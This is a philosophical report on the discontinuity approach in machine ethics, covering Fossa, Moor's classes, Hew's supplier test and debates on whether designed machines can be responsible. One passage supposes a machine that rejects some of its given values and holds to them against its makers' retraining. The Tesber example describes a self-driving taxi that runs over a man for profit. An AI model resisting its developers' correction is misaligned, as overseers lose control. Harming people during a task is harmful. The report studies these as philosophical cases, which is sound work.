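# The discontinuity approach to artificial morality: machines whose actions matter morally but which are not moral agents

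## What the discontinuity approach says

The discontinuity approach is a position in machine ethics, the study of whether and how machines can take moral considerations into account. It holds that human moral agents and machines differ in kind. A machine's actions can be right or wrong in their effects, and engineers can build it to follow moral standards, but none of this makes it a moral agent in the sense that an ordinary adult is. The philosopher Fabio Fossa (2018) named the position in *Artificial moral agents* and contrasted it with the continuity approach, which holds that there is no significant qualitative difference between human and artificial moral agents.

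When a video platform's program picks the next clips for a child, it relies on viewing data and the platform's stock of videos. Depending on both, offensive or discriminatory clips can end up on the list. Fossa (2020), in *Etica funzionale. Considerazioni filosofiche sulla teoria dell'agire morale artificiale*, compares this with a person choosing videos for friends. That person considers the friends' tastes but also judges what is fit to show, and this judgement matters more when the viewers are minors. Whoever hands the selection to an algorithm also hands over this moral task, which goes undone if nobody has thought about it.

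Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, name other cases with higher stakes, including self-driving cars, healthcare robots that look after patients' safety, and social robots that guide children through lessons. In all of them the machine performs ethically relevant actions, meaning actions that people can judge by moral standards because of their effects or the norms they meet or break. Both approaches accept this, but they disagree about what sort of thing is performing the actions.

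### Agents, patients and artificial moral agents

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold morally responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it is a moral agent. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. The child at the screen is also a patient, and is growing into an agent. The discontinuity approach concerns only agency, so someone who accepts it can still believe a machine might one day be a moral patient.

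An artificial moral agent (AMA) is a machine built to take moral considerations into account when it chooses what to do. Fossa traces the idea to delegation. A system that works without constant supervision can produce results that depart from people's moral expectations. One remedy is to give it a computational counterpart of moral judgement, so that its output is close enough to what a typical user would have produced in the same circumstances. Another is to leave the technical part of a task to the machine and the moral part to a person, an option discussed for weapons, surgical robots and cars.

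The term "artificial moral agent" is awkward because it seems to assume that the machine is a moral agent. This report uses it without that assumption. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attempts to build such systems, uses "ethical machine" instead to avoid the problem. It also cites a stricter definition of moral agency from the philosopher Kenneth Himma. On Himma's account, a moral agent must first be an agent, which requires mental states that are about something, such as beliefs and aims, and that can lead to action. It must also be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules and apply them correctly in the standard cases. Software can plausibly apply the rules, but people disagree about whether it could meet the other conditions.

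### Moor's four classes

The most widely used classification of machines by moral standing comes from the philosopher James Moor, who published it in 2006 and restated it for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Versions of the video recommender would fall into the first three of its four classes.

Ethical impact agents are things whose operation has moral consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples are a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time and the robot jockeys of Qatar, which reduce the need to exploit children as camel riders. The consequences can change between good and bad even if the machine stays the same. Moor imagines a program that stores years as two digits, does good until the end of 1999 and does harm from then on. A recommender that ranks videos purely by what similar viewers have watched is also an ethical impact agent.

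Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Cockpit alarms warn pilots who fly too near the ground, and cash machines check the account and pay out the right amount. Fossa adds a program that advertises jobs on a social network, whose designers made it ignore the user's gender wherever considering it would discriminate. Designers can also build in vice, as in Moor's example of a home computer that a virus has made send spam. The video service becomes an implicit ethical agent when its engineers make the program skip every flagged title on a child's account rather than weigh whether to show it.

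Explicit ethical agents, in Moor's words, "identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations" and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. He describes them as acting from ethics and not merely according to it. In Fossa's account, such a machine calculates different courses of operation against parameters that correspond to moral values, operates on the result, and outputs information that accounts for the calculation, a counterpart of what people call justification. Moor's example is the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act, and in 2009 he still thought sophisticated machines of this class were futuristic. A 2020 survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues described 48 machines with an explicit sensitivity to ethical variables, either built or specified in enough detail to build. Some are simple. Robohub's *How ethical is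 your ethical robot* describes a robot with a "consequence engine", an internal simulation that estimates the results of its possible actions. A recommender of this class might weigh the value of a truthful but frightening news clip against the viewer's age, leave the clip out, and give the reason. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, can already write out such a weighing on request.

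Full ethical agents also make moral judgements across many situations and can often justify them. Moor sets them apart by features he calls metaphysical: consciousness, intentionality (the capacity to have states that are about something) and free will. Normal adult humans are his prime example, so the aunt who picks her nephew's videos by hand is in this class.

Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents, because full agents might never exist and he thought implicit ones were too modest a goal. He left open whether a robot could become a full agent and thought the work could proceed without an answer. In an earlier version, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) remarked that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be only a matter of degree. He did not say this about the difference between explicit and full agents.

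Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never says what a moral agent is, and that an autopilot, which they would class as an implicit ethical agent, may not be an agent of any kind. Moor's scheme has lasted despite these weaknesses, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its four classes as a tool for regulators working under the European Union's AI Act.

### Wallach and Allen's chart

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) uses a chart rather than a list like Moor's. Its two axes are autonomy and sensitivity to moral values. *Machine Morality*, a Yale Scientific article written with Wallach's help, explains autonomy as what a technology has the power to do and sensitivity as what inputs it can use in deciding. A hammer has neither. An autopilot has a good deal of autonomy but very little moral sensitivity, while a program that talks medical students through ethical cases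 has very little autonomy but a good deal of moral sensitivity.

The chart has three regions. Operational morality is near the origin, where Fossa, describing the chart, places gun safety catches and speed bumps, inert devices whose moral purpose comes entirely from the people who designed and installed them. Full moral agency, which only human beings are known to have, is in the far corner. Functional morality is between the two. It is a machine's capacity to fit its operation to moral values, and describing it requires no claim about the machine's inner life. According to the book, moral agents "monitor and regulate their behavior in light of the harms" they may cause or the duties they may neglect, a standard that requires much less than conscious agency. In *The Conscience Of The Machine*, Wallach explains when a machine needs more than operational morality. As long as its designers can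 predict every situation it will meet, they can decide its conduct beforehand. Once they cannot, the machine has to process moral considerations itself while it selects a course of action.

An arrow on the chart shows that technology tends to move towards more autonomy. Sensitivity to values does not develop by itself and is harder to engineer, which is why Wallach and Allen make it the task of machine ethics. This diagnosis fits the video recommender quite well, since the program chooses for very large numbers of viewers without supervision and may have almost nothing that detects how a video would affect a nine-year-old. One can accept the diagnosis without taking a view on whether machines can reach the far corner of the chart.

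### Where one approach draws a line and the other cuts it

The continuity approach places everything from hammers to adult humans on a single continuous scale, and machines move along it as technology progresses. Yale Scientific reports that Wallach proposed such a scale, a "continuum of moral agency" for all technology.

Fossa objects to the drawing's assumption that "autonomy" and "sensitivity to values" mean the same thing at every point. In robotics, autonomy is the ability to carry out a given task without constant supervision, whereas in moral philosophy it includes deciding which ends are worth pursuing. Sensitivity raises the same worry. Yale Scientific illustrates it with a thermostat, which is sensitive to temperature, but it takes some argument to connect that to sensitivity to cruelty. If the words change meaning along the line, the line joins different quantities, and its smoothness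 doesn't show that machines and moral agents differ only in degree.

The discontinuity approach therefore draws the line between functional morality and full moral agency, which in Moor's scheme is the line between explicit and full ethical agents. Differences of degree remain below that line. An explicit agent can be better or worse at its job, and the border between implicit and explicit agents can be as blurred as Moor suspected. Fossa draws the line there on the grounds that people set and question the values they live by, whereas a machine carries out values that others have set or approved. On Fossa's account, more computing power makes a machine better at carrying out those values but does not enable it to set its own.

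He argues that the continuity thinker wrongly moves from analogy to homology. An analogy is a likeness between things that remain different, while a homology, in his usage, puts both things under the same description and obscures their differences. An engineer who copies some of the outward pattern of moral conduct has produced an analogy. Anyone who calls the copy a moral agent like any other is claiming a homology, and needs a separate argument for it.

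Fossa finds the slide in official documents too. In December 2018 the European Commission's expert group on AI published draft ethics guidelines that listed artificial moral agents among possible long-term risks, next to artificial consciousness. A note defined a moral agent as a system that autonomously generates and acts on normative judgements. The group could not agree whether such risks were real. In Fossa's view, the continuity reading does damage here because it groups AMAs with the speculative machines of the far future, and people who reject the speculation then reject the modest engineering too.

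The continuity approach is more reasonable than science fiction makes it seem. Fossa concedes that it is intuitive, and it lets one compare systems with each other and with people. Its best-known charts also commit their makers to few claims. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach acknowledges that some theorists deny robots can really make moral decisions, arguing that robots lack a conscience, moral feelings, consciousness and free choice. He replies that even if these theorists are correct, there is still a practical need to build some moral decision-making into robots.

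### Mentors or tools

The full title of Fossa's 2018 paper includes the question of whether artificial moral agents are "moral mentors or sensible tools". The idea of machines as moral mentors comes from two philosophers who, in his reading, took the continuity approach to its extreme.

Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* discusses superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. To the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit, Bostrom argues, a superintelligence could do it better than human thinkers, and people could delegate moral questions to it. They could ask it, for example, how they would have judged some outcome if they had thought about it carefully for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. This argument applies only to moral questions that have correct answers which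 reasoning and evidence can reach, and Bostrom does not try to show that all moral questions are like that. Accuracy is also only part of moral agency, since a system could give excellent ethical advice without acting for moral reasons. Bostrom also leaves the choice of the system's top goal to its designers, so even his superintelligence would start from values that people had given it.

Eric Dietrich goes further in *Homo sapiens 2.0*. He says people become moral by grasping that others are genuine beings like themselves and therefore matter as they do. But evolution has left humans with strong preferences for their kin, their group and their chances of mating, which limit how moral the species can become. A machine would lack that evolutionary past, so if it were given sympathy, which Dietrich thinks is less difficult than it sounds, it would be morally superior to humans. He concludes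 that humans ought to build such machines and then bring about their own extinction. This is an extreme version of the continuity approach. It holds that morality "clearly comes in degrees" and places people below such machines on the same scale. The ranking depends on that shared scale, but even if the ranking is right, the extinction does not follow, since one being's moral superiority is not normally a reason for another to disappear.

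The same reasoning applies to practical debates. Fossa cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues for autonomous weapons on the grounds that well-designed robot soldiers would feel no fear, rage or exhaustion and so would not commit the wrongs that these drive human soldiers to commit. A discontinuity thinker can agree that such a weapon might cause fewer atrocities, and that this would count in its favour, but deny that the weapon would be a more ethical soldier.

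The "sensible tools" side of the paper is based on the work of Deborah Johnson, who sees computers as part of morality because people make and use them, and Joanna Bryson, who distinguishes artefacts built for a purpose from agents that set purposes. Fossa connects both with older ideas from Martin Heidegger and Hans Jonas about how people relate to the technology they make. Jonas had already distinguished having a purpose from carrying one out.

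Fossa concludes that machine ethics as a project must postulate the continuity approach, but that the discontinuity approach gives a clearer understanding of what AMAs are, how to face the moral problems they raise, and how machine ethics differs from moral philosophy. It is slightly odd for a field to need an assumption that is then rejected on philosophical grounds. Fossa's 2020 essay makes this less odd by arguing that machine ethics can proceed on the analogy alone. On his account, engineers need the machine's outputs to resemble those of a morally careful person closely enough, and they can pursue that resemblance without believing that anything more lies behind it. On this later view, the postulate looks more like a working assumption about outputs than a thesis about what machines are.

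### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that machines are not moral agents may mean any of these:

- No present machine is a moral agent.
- No machine could ever be one.
- Nobody should treat machines as moral agents.

The discontinuity approach holds that present machines are not moral agents, but that claim alone does not make someone a discontinuity thinker. Moor did not expect full ethical agents in the foreseeable future, and Yale Scientific reports Wallach as saying that machines with full moral agency were far off. Both claims allow for a continuum on which present machines may just have a long way to go. The discontinuity approach adds that present machines fall short because they lack something that more of what they already have would not supply. On this view, better filters and more fluent reasons in next year's recommender would not be grounds for calling it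 a moral agent.

The impossibility claim is much stronger. Moor's 2006 paper discusses two arguments from people who see a "bright line" in front of full ethical agency. The first is that only full ethical agents are ethical agents at all, a view that Wandmacher (2016) defends against Moor in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*. The second, the only one that yields the impossibility claim, is that no machine can have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor thought that machine ethics remained possible on either argument.

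The discontinuity approach does not need the claim that machines can never be moral agents. If two things differ in kind, improving one does not produce the other, but someone might still produce the other by a different route. Improving a photograph of a bridge will never produce a bridge, for example, but people can still build one. Some of Fossa's wording is stronger than this, and the 2020 essay excludes the setting of values from a machine's moral functioning by definition. But a definition cannot establish what engineers will never make. A machine that set and questioned its own values would fall outside Fossa's definition and would have to be judged afresh. Moor also mentions an argument that humans are machines and humans have ethics. If that argument is sound, the claim that machines can never be moral agents is false. The discontinuity approach would still hold, provided that it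 contrasts moral agents with artefacts made to carry out tasks, whatever either is made of.

The claim about treatment is practical, and it does not follow from the other two. People often describe a machine as if it had a mind because the description is useful. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Moor recommends doing this with explicit ethical agents. If we assume that a robot believes certain principles and wants to do the right thing, we can predict what it will do. We can talk this way without thinking that the robot is a moral agent. People can also have reasons unrelated to agency for keeping decisions from machines. Moor says that a robot might be perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she could still justifiably prefer to choose it herself.

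The discontinuity approach bears directly on one part of the treatment question, which is blame. If a machine cannot act for moral reasons, it is a factual mistake to blame it instead of the people who built or deployed it. Moor advises holding robots that lack full agency responsible only in the causal sense, as one might a faulty brake, and repairing them. The approach has no special evidence about how a machine should present itself to a child or how politely people should speak to it, because the answers depend on how these behaviors affect the people involved.

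Defenders of the approach need to explain what machines lack that moral agency requires, preferably in terms that someone could check against an actual system. Fossa and Bryson look for the difference in where a machine's values come from. Others look to consciousness and intention.

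## Testing for moral agency by asking where a machine's values come from

The origin of a machine's values is easier to investigate than most of the things philosophers say machines lack. Nobody can inspect a recommender program for free will, but its makers can usually say what goal they gave it, which data they used and who approved the result. Fossa arrived at this test because he agrees with Moor that arguments about consciousness, intentionality and free will are unlikely to settle anything. He looks instead at what full moral agents do that explicit ethical agents do not.

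His argument has four steps:

1. A full moral agent acts on values and also works out which values to act on. In human life the two are inseparable, because anyone trying to live by what they care about keeps having to ask what is worth caring about.
2. Machines enter society as things that people make to carry out tasks. People expect a machine's operation to fit values they already hold, and do not expect the machine to settle what those values should be.
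3. So people either fix a machine's values beforehand, by writing them into the program, or approve them afterwards, when the machine has picked up patterns from data. The machine's relation to values is therefore mediated, while people's own relation to them is direct.
4. Setting values is a different activity from fitting an operation to them, not a larger amount of the same one, so no gain in computing power closes the gap.

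Step 4 is plausible if the earlier steps hold. A pocket calculator made a million times faster would be no closer to deciding which sums are worth doing.

The move from step 2 to step 3 is weaker, because step 2 describes what people want from machines, while step 3 describes what machines are like. A family that hires a driver wants him to follow directions and has no interest in his views on how to live, but he has such views anyway. Fossa has to show that a machine, unlike the driver, has nothing beyond its job. He comes closest to showing this when he discusses orders.

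### People who follow orders

Heteronomy, the opposite of autonomy, is Immanuel Kant's term for being governed by values from outside. Fossa calls people heteronomous when they adopt values without examining them, perhaps because the values are old, widespread or endorsed by an authority. Machines seem to fit this description. Fossa argues that they fit it better than any person has, and that the concept had no real instance before artificial agents.

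Suppose an officer orders a soldier to clear a village, but the order does not say what to do about an old man who cannot walk. Fossa draws on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's point that whoever receives an order must understand it and apply it to the situation, and that this room for judgement also makes refusal possible. He also draws on Hans Jonas, who analysed the same situation in terms of purposes. The soldier need not share the officer's purpose, but for the time being he has made carrying it out his own purpose, for his own reasons, such as pay, fear or loyalty. The officer can only pretend that the soldier has temporarily stopped being a person and become a tool (Jonas uses the word "robot").

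A human being cannot be completely heteronomous, because deciding to hand over one's judgement is itself a use of judgement. This is why people who say they "only followed orders" do not escape moral blame, and Fossa cites Hannah Arendt's discussion of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who helped to organise the Holocaust. When we call someone heteronomous, we are criticising them for failing to think.

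A machine makes no such decision. A navigation program, for example, does not first decide to go along with the driver, so calling it heteronomous describes it without criticizing it. Fossa uses this point to dismiss the fear that artificial moral agents would be like mindless bureaucrats or psychopaths, since those words apply to people who have failed at something the machine was never doing. We want uncritical obedience from a navigation program, even though it worries us in an official.

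This argument is persuasive about soldiers. It applies to machines only if nothing inside them corresponds to the soldier's decision to go along. Hardly anyone would dispute that premise for a navigation program. The premise needs an argument when the system is more capable, but Fossa mostly relies on his definition of what artificial agents do.

Jonas originally distinguished having a purpose from carrying one out in order to criticise cybernetics, whose theorists compared organisms with goal-seeking machines. Bryson and Kime (2011), in *Just an Artifact*, class AI programs as purpose-built artefacts, and Fossa credits them with the contrasting term "purpose-setting agents". One of their examples is the chess computer Deep Blue, which could beat most human players. Nothing in its program represented power or human society, so it was not playing to dominate anybody. Another is the internet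 worm of 1988, which spread because its author wanted copies running on as many machines as possible. Worms compete for processor time, but they don't intend to, just as a bomb doesn't intend to destroy a city.

The two pairs of terms sort cases like these quickly, but they are less useful for unclear cases because they don't explain how anything comes to set purposes. Bryson and Kime themselves describe the human mixture of desires for power, love and community as at least partly an accident of evolution. People did not set those purposes either. If people are purpose-setters anyway, it must be because of what they do with the desires they start with, and calling a machine purpose-built leaves open whether it could do the same.

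*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, a 2026 restatement of the view, has the same problem. It defines artificial agency as behaviour that looks goal-directed but derives from programmed or trained objectives, and it assigns responsibility to the people who design and delegate. This may well be the right way to allocate responsibility, but the definition needs an argument to persuade anyone who doubts that trained objectives exclude moral agency.

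### The mortgage example

One possible objection to step 3 is that many systems now learn from data, so nobody gives them their values. Fossa answers this in a long footnote.

A lender trains a system to advise on mortgage applications, and the system turns out to discriminate against applicants because of their skin colour. Fossa says, surely rightly, that it would be unreasonable, though possible in principle, for the lender to treat this as new evidence that such discrimination may be acceptable. The lender should keep the value of non-discrimination and correct the system, starting by checking whether the data was adequate. If the system came from an evolutionary method, in which many candidate programs compete, the lender should revise the fitness function, the score that decides which programs survive.

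Fossa explains that the system found a statistical regularity and never considered whether anything ought to be so. It extracted a parameter that only people looking from outside would connect with a moral value. He therefore distinguishes how a system gets its values from how it relates to them. Whether engineers write the values in or let the system derive them from examples, the values are a given for the system, and people filter what comes out.

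The lending example shows that a system can learn its own decision rules, in ways its makers did not foresee, without becoming a source of values. People who are impressed that nobody wrote the rules often miss this. Humans still have authority over the values in a lending system, and few applicants would want the system to have that authority instead.

When a bank corrects its lending system for discriminatory refusals, it applies a standard the system did not set, but this doesn't prove that the system is incapable of a direct relation to values. If a human loan officer had picked up the same pattern of refusals from colleagues, the bank would correct her too, without reconsidering the value of non-discrimination, and nobody would infer that she is not a moral agent.

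The officer can come to see that the refusals were wrong, or defend them and take the blame. She can also object to another rule, such as the bank's refusal of everyone without a permanent address, and persuade her managers to change it. The mortgage system, which only scores applications, can do none of this. The example may seem to show more than it does, partly because we already know how little a scoring program can do.

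Fossa also picked a value that nobody in the story doubts. Lenders might disagree about whether to consider an applicant's postcode, and they could learn from a system's results that their policy has an effect they had not noticed and now want to avoid. On his account, people would still be the ones who changed the policy. That is true, but the loan officer's managers also have to accept her objection before anything changes.

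### Hew's chain of suppliers

Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, looks for a condition that would disqualify a machine from moral praise or blame. He begins with a mousetrap. Its rule is to monitor the pressure on the trigger and spring the trap if the pressure passes a threshold. People supplied that rule, so the mousetrap deserves no praise and the people have all the responsibility.

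He generalises by tracing a system's rules back to whatever supplied them, then to whatever supplied that supplier's rules, and so on. Each stage may have several suppliers, so there may be many chains. If every chain reaches human beings outside the system after a finite number of steps, the system is not a moral agent, and those human beings are responsible for it. A praiseworthy agent therefore must not get its rules for behaviour, or the mechanisms that supply those rules, entirely from external humans.

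The clause about mechanisms deals with learning. A machine learning system changes how it turns inputs into outputs, but the program that makes the changes stays as a programmer wrote it. The same goes for self-modifying code, and for evolutionary computing, where people specify how candidates multiply and which ones to discard. Hew names *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) as his closest precedent. In that paper, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf asked whether a program that rewrites itself could free its designer of responsibility, and concluded that the designer keeps some. Hew adds that one can split such a program into a part that changes and a part that makes the changes, and that with foreseeable technology the second part stays fixed.

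A reviewer asked Hew whether responsibility might dwindle if a person built a machine that built a more sophisticated machine, and so on for many generations. Hew replies that if the last machine is a mousetrap, it is the same mousetrap however many machines came before it. He also imagines someone who switches on a machine but can't predict what it will build. She is responsible for what it builds, and it would be odd if she became less responsible on learning that the machine had secretly produced a long line of other machines along the way. This seems a good answer to anyone who hopes to escape responsibility by adding layers of automation.

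A system could pass Hew's test if it rewrote the rules of its own supplier, which then rewrote the system's rules, and so on until nothing people wrote was left. Writing in 2014, he considered this beyond foreseeable technology but did not claim it was impossible. He thought neural networks might offer a path, because the state of one unit can define rules for others. But he excluded networks whose weights come from training that humans apply, so an ordinary LLM fails his test. If a model wrote the training program for its successor, that alone would only add a step between people and the successor's rules. The model would have to replace what people originally supplied, including the procedure for making replacements.

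Hew says this is a test for denying moral agency, so a system that passes it may still not be a moral agent. It is harder to explain how a human adult passes. Hew proposes, without arguing for it, that an adult in her right mind is among the suppliers of her own rules, so one chain of suppliers leads from her back to herself forever. But she did not supply her own rules at birth. She began to at some point, using a capacity for learning that she had not supplied either. If that is enough for her to pass, a machine that modifies itself using an inherited learning procedure seems to have a similar claim. Her procedure came from evolution and the machine's came from engineers, and Hew needs to explain why that difference should matter.

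### Genes, parents and engineers

Critics' main objection to all these arguments is that human beings also get their values from outside, through genes, parents, schools and neighbours. If that disqualifies machines as moral agents, it seems to disqualify everybody.

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, address the objection after presenting the argument from origins in its most ambitious form. They assume, for the sake of argument, that engineers will one day build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their values and adopt those best supported by reasons. They argue that such robots might still not be responsible for what they do, because engineers gave them these capacities.

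The argument for this test relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought through over years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he has brainwashers secretly erase her competing values and install Ann's. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it, and endorses her new life when she reflects on it. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since their minds are now alike in the relevant ways, the difference in autonomy must come from their histories.

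Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in Beth's position. A robot can learn, but it needs an objective before it will do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning, where a system adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward, the objective is the reward function. Engineers supply it, the robot cannot get rid of it, and it guides everything the robot learns later. They reply to the objection about genes and upbringing that what matters is the kind of outside determination, not the mere fact of it.

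That is the right sort of reply, but they don't say enough about which kinds are harmless. The brainwashers erased values Beth already had, whereas a new robot has none to erase. Another of Mele's cases is closer to the robot's. A goddess called Diana creates a zygote, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a certain action thirty years later. Many people think Ernie is less responsible for the action than someone exactly like him who was conceived in the ordinary way. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) explains that this is awkward for the view that manipulation excuses people because it bypasses their existing capacities, since Ernie had no capacities to bypass.

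Hakli and Mäkelä also say that the source of the compulsion need not be an agent, which makes their difficulty worse. Nobody chose to be born with hunger or a fear of pain, and very few people can get rid of them. If motives that we did not choose and cannot get rid of undermine responsibility whatever their source, then evolution has undermined human responsibility too. The upbringing objection therefore succeeds against this version of the argument.

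In his doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) tries to supply the missing difference. He adapts an idea from the philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who look for the "causal source" of an action, meaning the factor with the strongest and most reliable causal connection to it. If you travel home because you decided to, your decision is normally the causal source, because across many circumstances you would have stayed away if you had decided otherwise. A friend's request may have contributed, but it was less closely tied to the outcome. Under Gudmunsen's condition, Agentless Sources, you are not autonomous in an action, and cannot be responsible for it, if its causal source is something another agent did.

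He limits the condition to agents because natural causes do not seem to excuse people in the same way. A distracted driver who hits a pothole and crashes is still responsible, even if the pothole has the strongest causal connection to the crash.

The condition handles upbringing quite well. Parents influence their children in countless ways, but they are not the causal source of most of what their grown-up children do. Choosing to have a child does not determine the child's genes, which depend on chance and cell biology. Evolution shapes everyone, but it is not an agent. A cult that indoctrinates someone from birth may be the causal source of much of what that person does, and Gudmunsen accepts that such a person will probably not be responsible for many of their actions. Most machines are not comparably independent of their designers. If the designers had wanted a different function, they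 would have built something that behaves differently.

Philosophers of free will call this a soft-line reply. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) introduces the division between soft-line and hard-line replies. Someone who takes the soft line agrees that the manipulated person is not responsible and looks for a relevant difference between that person and the rest of us. Someone who takes the hard line, which *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* also describes, holds that the manipulated person is free and responsible. Harry Frankfurt took this view. He thought that what we are matters, not how we came to be that way. If he was right, a robot with all the capacities that Hakli and Mäkelä grant would be responsible regardless of who built it, and every argument in this section would fail for such a robot.

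Gudmunsen's reply answers the crude objection that everyone is programmed, but a case from Mele raises a problem for it. Mele suggested that it would make no difference if Beth had walked through a strange electrical field that changed her exactly as the brainwashers did. Gudmunsen acknowledges that this Beth meets his condition for autonomy, because no agent changed her. Many people will find it hard to believe that her responsibility depends on whether anyone was operating the field.

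The reply also fits poorly with the discontinuity approach, because it relies on matters of degree. Causal connections can be stronger or weaker, and on Gudmunsen's account an agent loses responsibility in general only when other agents are the source of a sufficient proportion of its actions. Using his condition to separate people from machines therefore shows a very large difference between them, but not yet a difference in kind. LLMs raise a further difficulty because they learn from text by enormous numbers of people, most of whom were not designing anything. Gudmunsen thinks the designers' actions are still the causal source of what present machine learning systems do, but this is less obvious for an LLM than for a mousetrap.

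### Machines that criticise the values they were given

Fossa says that people both set and question their values. An LLM can produce good objections to the principles its developers gave it, and some developers now train models on both values and the reasons for them. So perhaps these systems already have part of the direct relation to values.

A model can write a criticism without being moved by it. Hakli and Mäkelä tell the story of a boy who absorbs the values of his father, a tyrannical soldier, and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to feel uncomfortable. He reflects on his goals, goes through a long crisis, gives up nearly everything he had valued, and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä ask whether anyone could imagine this story with a robot as the protagonist. A model that writes an excellent critique of an instruction and then carries the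 instruction out has done much less than the mercenary did. If the model changes its behaviour because its training taught it to defer to such critiques, Fossa can still say that it is carrying out a value it was given.

But the mercenary's discomfort with the killing presumably came from his genes or from some part of his upbringing that his father had not controlled. He used some of his inherited values to reject others, which is probably how most people revise their values. A machine would be doing something similar if it used some of its given values to reject others and kept to the result under pressure from its makers.

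Fossa could answer that people would treat such a machine as faulty and retrain it, as they would the mortgage system. They no doubt would, but this shows what people expect from machines, not whether the machine is a moral agent. Armies have shot deserters for failing to do what was expected of them, even though the deserters were moral agents.

So the objection from self-criticism fails for systems that only write criticisms when asked. But it does refute the stronger claim that anything that starts with values it was given can never acquire a direct relation to them, because every human starts that way.

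*The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (2026) does not count a system as responsibly autonomous if it merely responds to a reward supplied from outside, or follows norms without any conflict between its own motives. To show that a system qualifies, investigators must find the internal processes that the theory predicts as well as behaviour that matches a human's. No system has yet been through the full set of tests. The paper leaves open whether machines could qualify in future, and includes a transfer of responsibility to them among the possibilities people should prepare for.

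### Whether a designed machine could be responsible

Gudmunsen uses his condition to argue that design does not always rule out responsibility. He defines design as intentionally making or modifying material so that the resulting system has a function. Designers normally become the causal source of most of what their systems do. But if they could arrange for chance or natural forces to be that source instead, the resulting agent could be autonomous.

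He doubts that chance alone would work. If a designer writes a list of desires and a random process chooses among them, the list still largely determines what the machine wants. If the desires themselves are random, the machine probably won't be a coherent agent. Even an engineer who sincerely sets out to build a free agent decides what it can perceive and which actions are open to it, and so remains the source of its behavior.

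Gudmunsen's preferred route is artificial life, in which populations of simulated organisms evolve and their behavior comes from evolutionary forces rather than an engineer. He thinks existing evolutionary methods probably do not qualify, because the designers' choices still explain the results better than the evolution does. Hew would add that people write the selection rules. Even an evolved system would need careful design to keep its makers from becoming the causal source again, and Gudmunsen would call it a moral agent only if it also responded adequately to moral reasons. In 2025 he broadened the argument beyond his own condition, holding that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility, though such agents would be much harder to design under some theories than others.

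This argument succeeds against the claim that no designed machine could ever be a moral agent, but it gives little reason to count present machines as moral agents. Gudmunsen, like Fossa and Hew, holds that no existing designed system is a moral agent, and neither is anything that traditional machine learning produces. On all three views, a lender's model or a hospital's chatbot is not a moral agent.

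Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) raise a different challenge in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*. They doubt that history matters to every kind of blame, and they compare a human taxi driver, Travis, with a self-driving taxi, Tesber. Travis cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane, realises that stopping would take time and that nobody is watching, and runs the man over. Tesber, whose main goal is also to maximise profit, registers the same facts and does the same thing. The philosophers argue that if Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to moral considerations, then so is Tesber.

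Hakli and Mäkelä would object that engineers gave Tesber its goal. Altehenger and colleagues reply that an agent can be ruthless regardless of where its ruthlessness came from. Travis may be ruthless because of a bad childhood, or because evil neuroscientists interfered with his brain. Either cause might make it unfair to punish him, but he would still be ruthless, and we could still judge him badly for what he did. They call this blame in the attributability sense, which combines a negative moral judgement of the agent with disapproval and does not imply that the agent deserves punishment.

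They are right about Travis, whose history might reduce what he deserves without making him any less ruthless. So the origin of an agent's values has more bearing on whether it deserves punishment than on whether we can call its conduct ruthless. Applying this to Tesber also requires assuming that Tesber has desires and can lack a desire to avoid killing people in the way Travis does. Altehenger and colleagues argue that several leading theories of desire allow this. If those theories are wrong, Tesber is ruthless only in the sense that an icy road is treacherous. Learning who programmed its goal will not tell us whether it is ruthless in that sense or in the way Travis is.

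## Testing for moral agency by asking about consciousness and intention

Travis seems to differ from an icy road because of what goes on inside him. He knows that a man is lying in the lane, he means to drive on, and it feels like something to be him as he does. Many philosophers think moral agency requires some inner condition of this kind and that machines lack it. Some think the missing condition is consciousness. Others think nothing inside a machine is really about anything, so the machine cannot mean what it says or intend what it does.

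"Consciousness" has two senses here. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when a burn hurts. Information is access-conscious if many mental systems can use it, so that whoever has it can remember it, reason with it and act on it. The philosopher Neil Levy holds that only access consciousness matters for moral responsibility. In *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, Madva (2019) sets out and disputes this view. The arguments that machines cannot be moral agents because they feel nothing are about phenomenal consciousness.

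### Arguments that a moral agent must be able to feel

Kenneth Himma starts from accountability. Dogs are agents, as Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, explains, because they perform acts, whereas a tree grows leaves without doing anything. A moral agent must meet a further standard:

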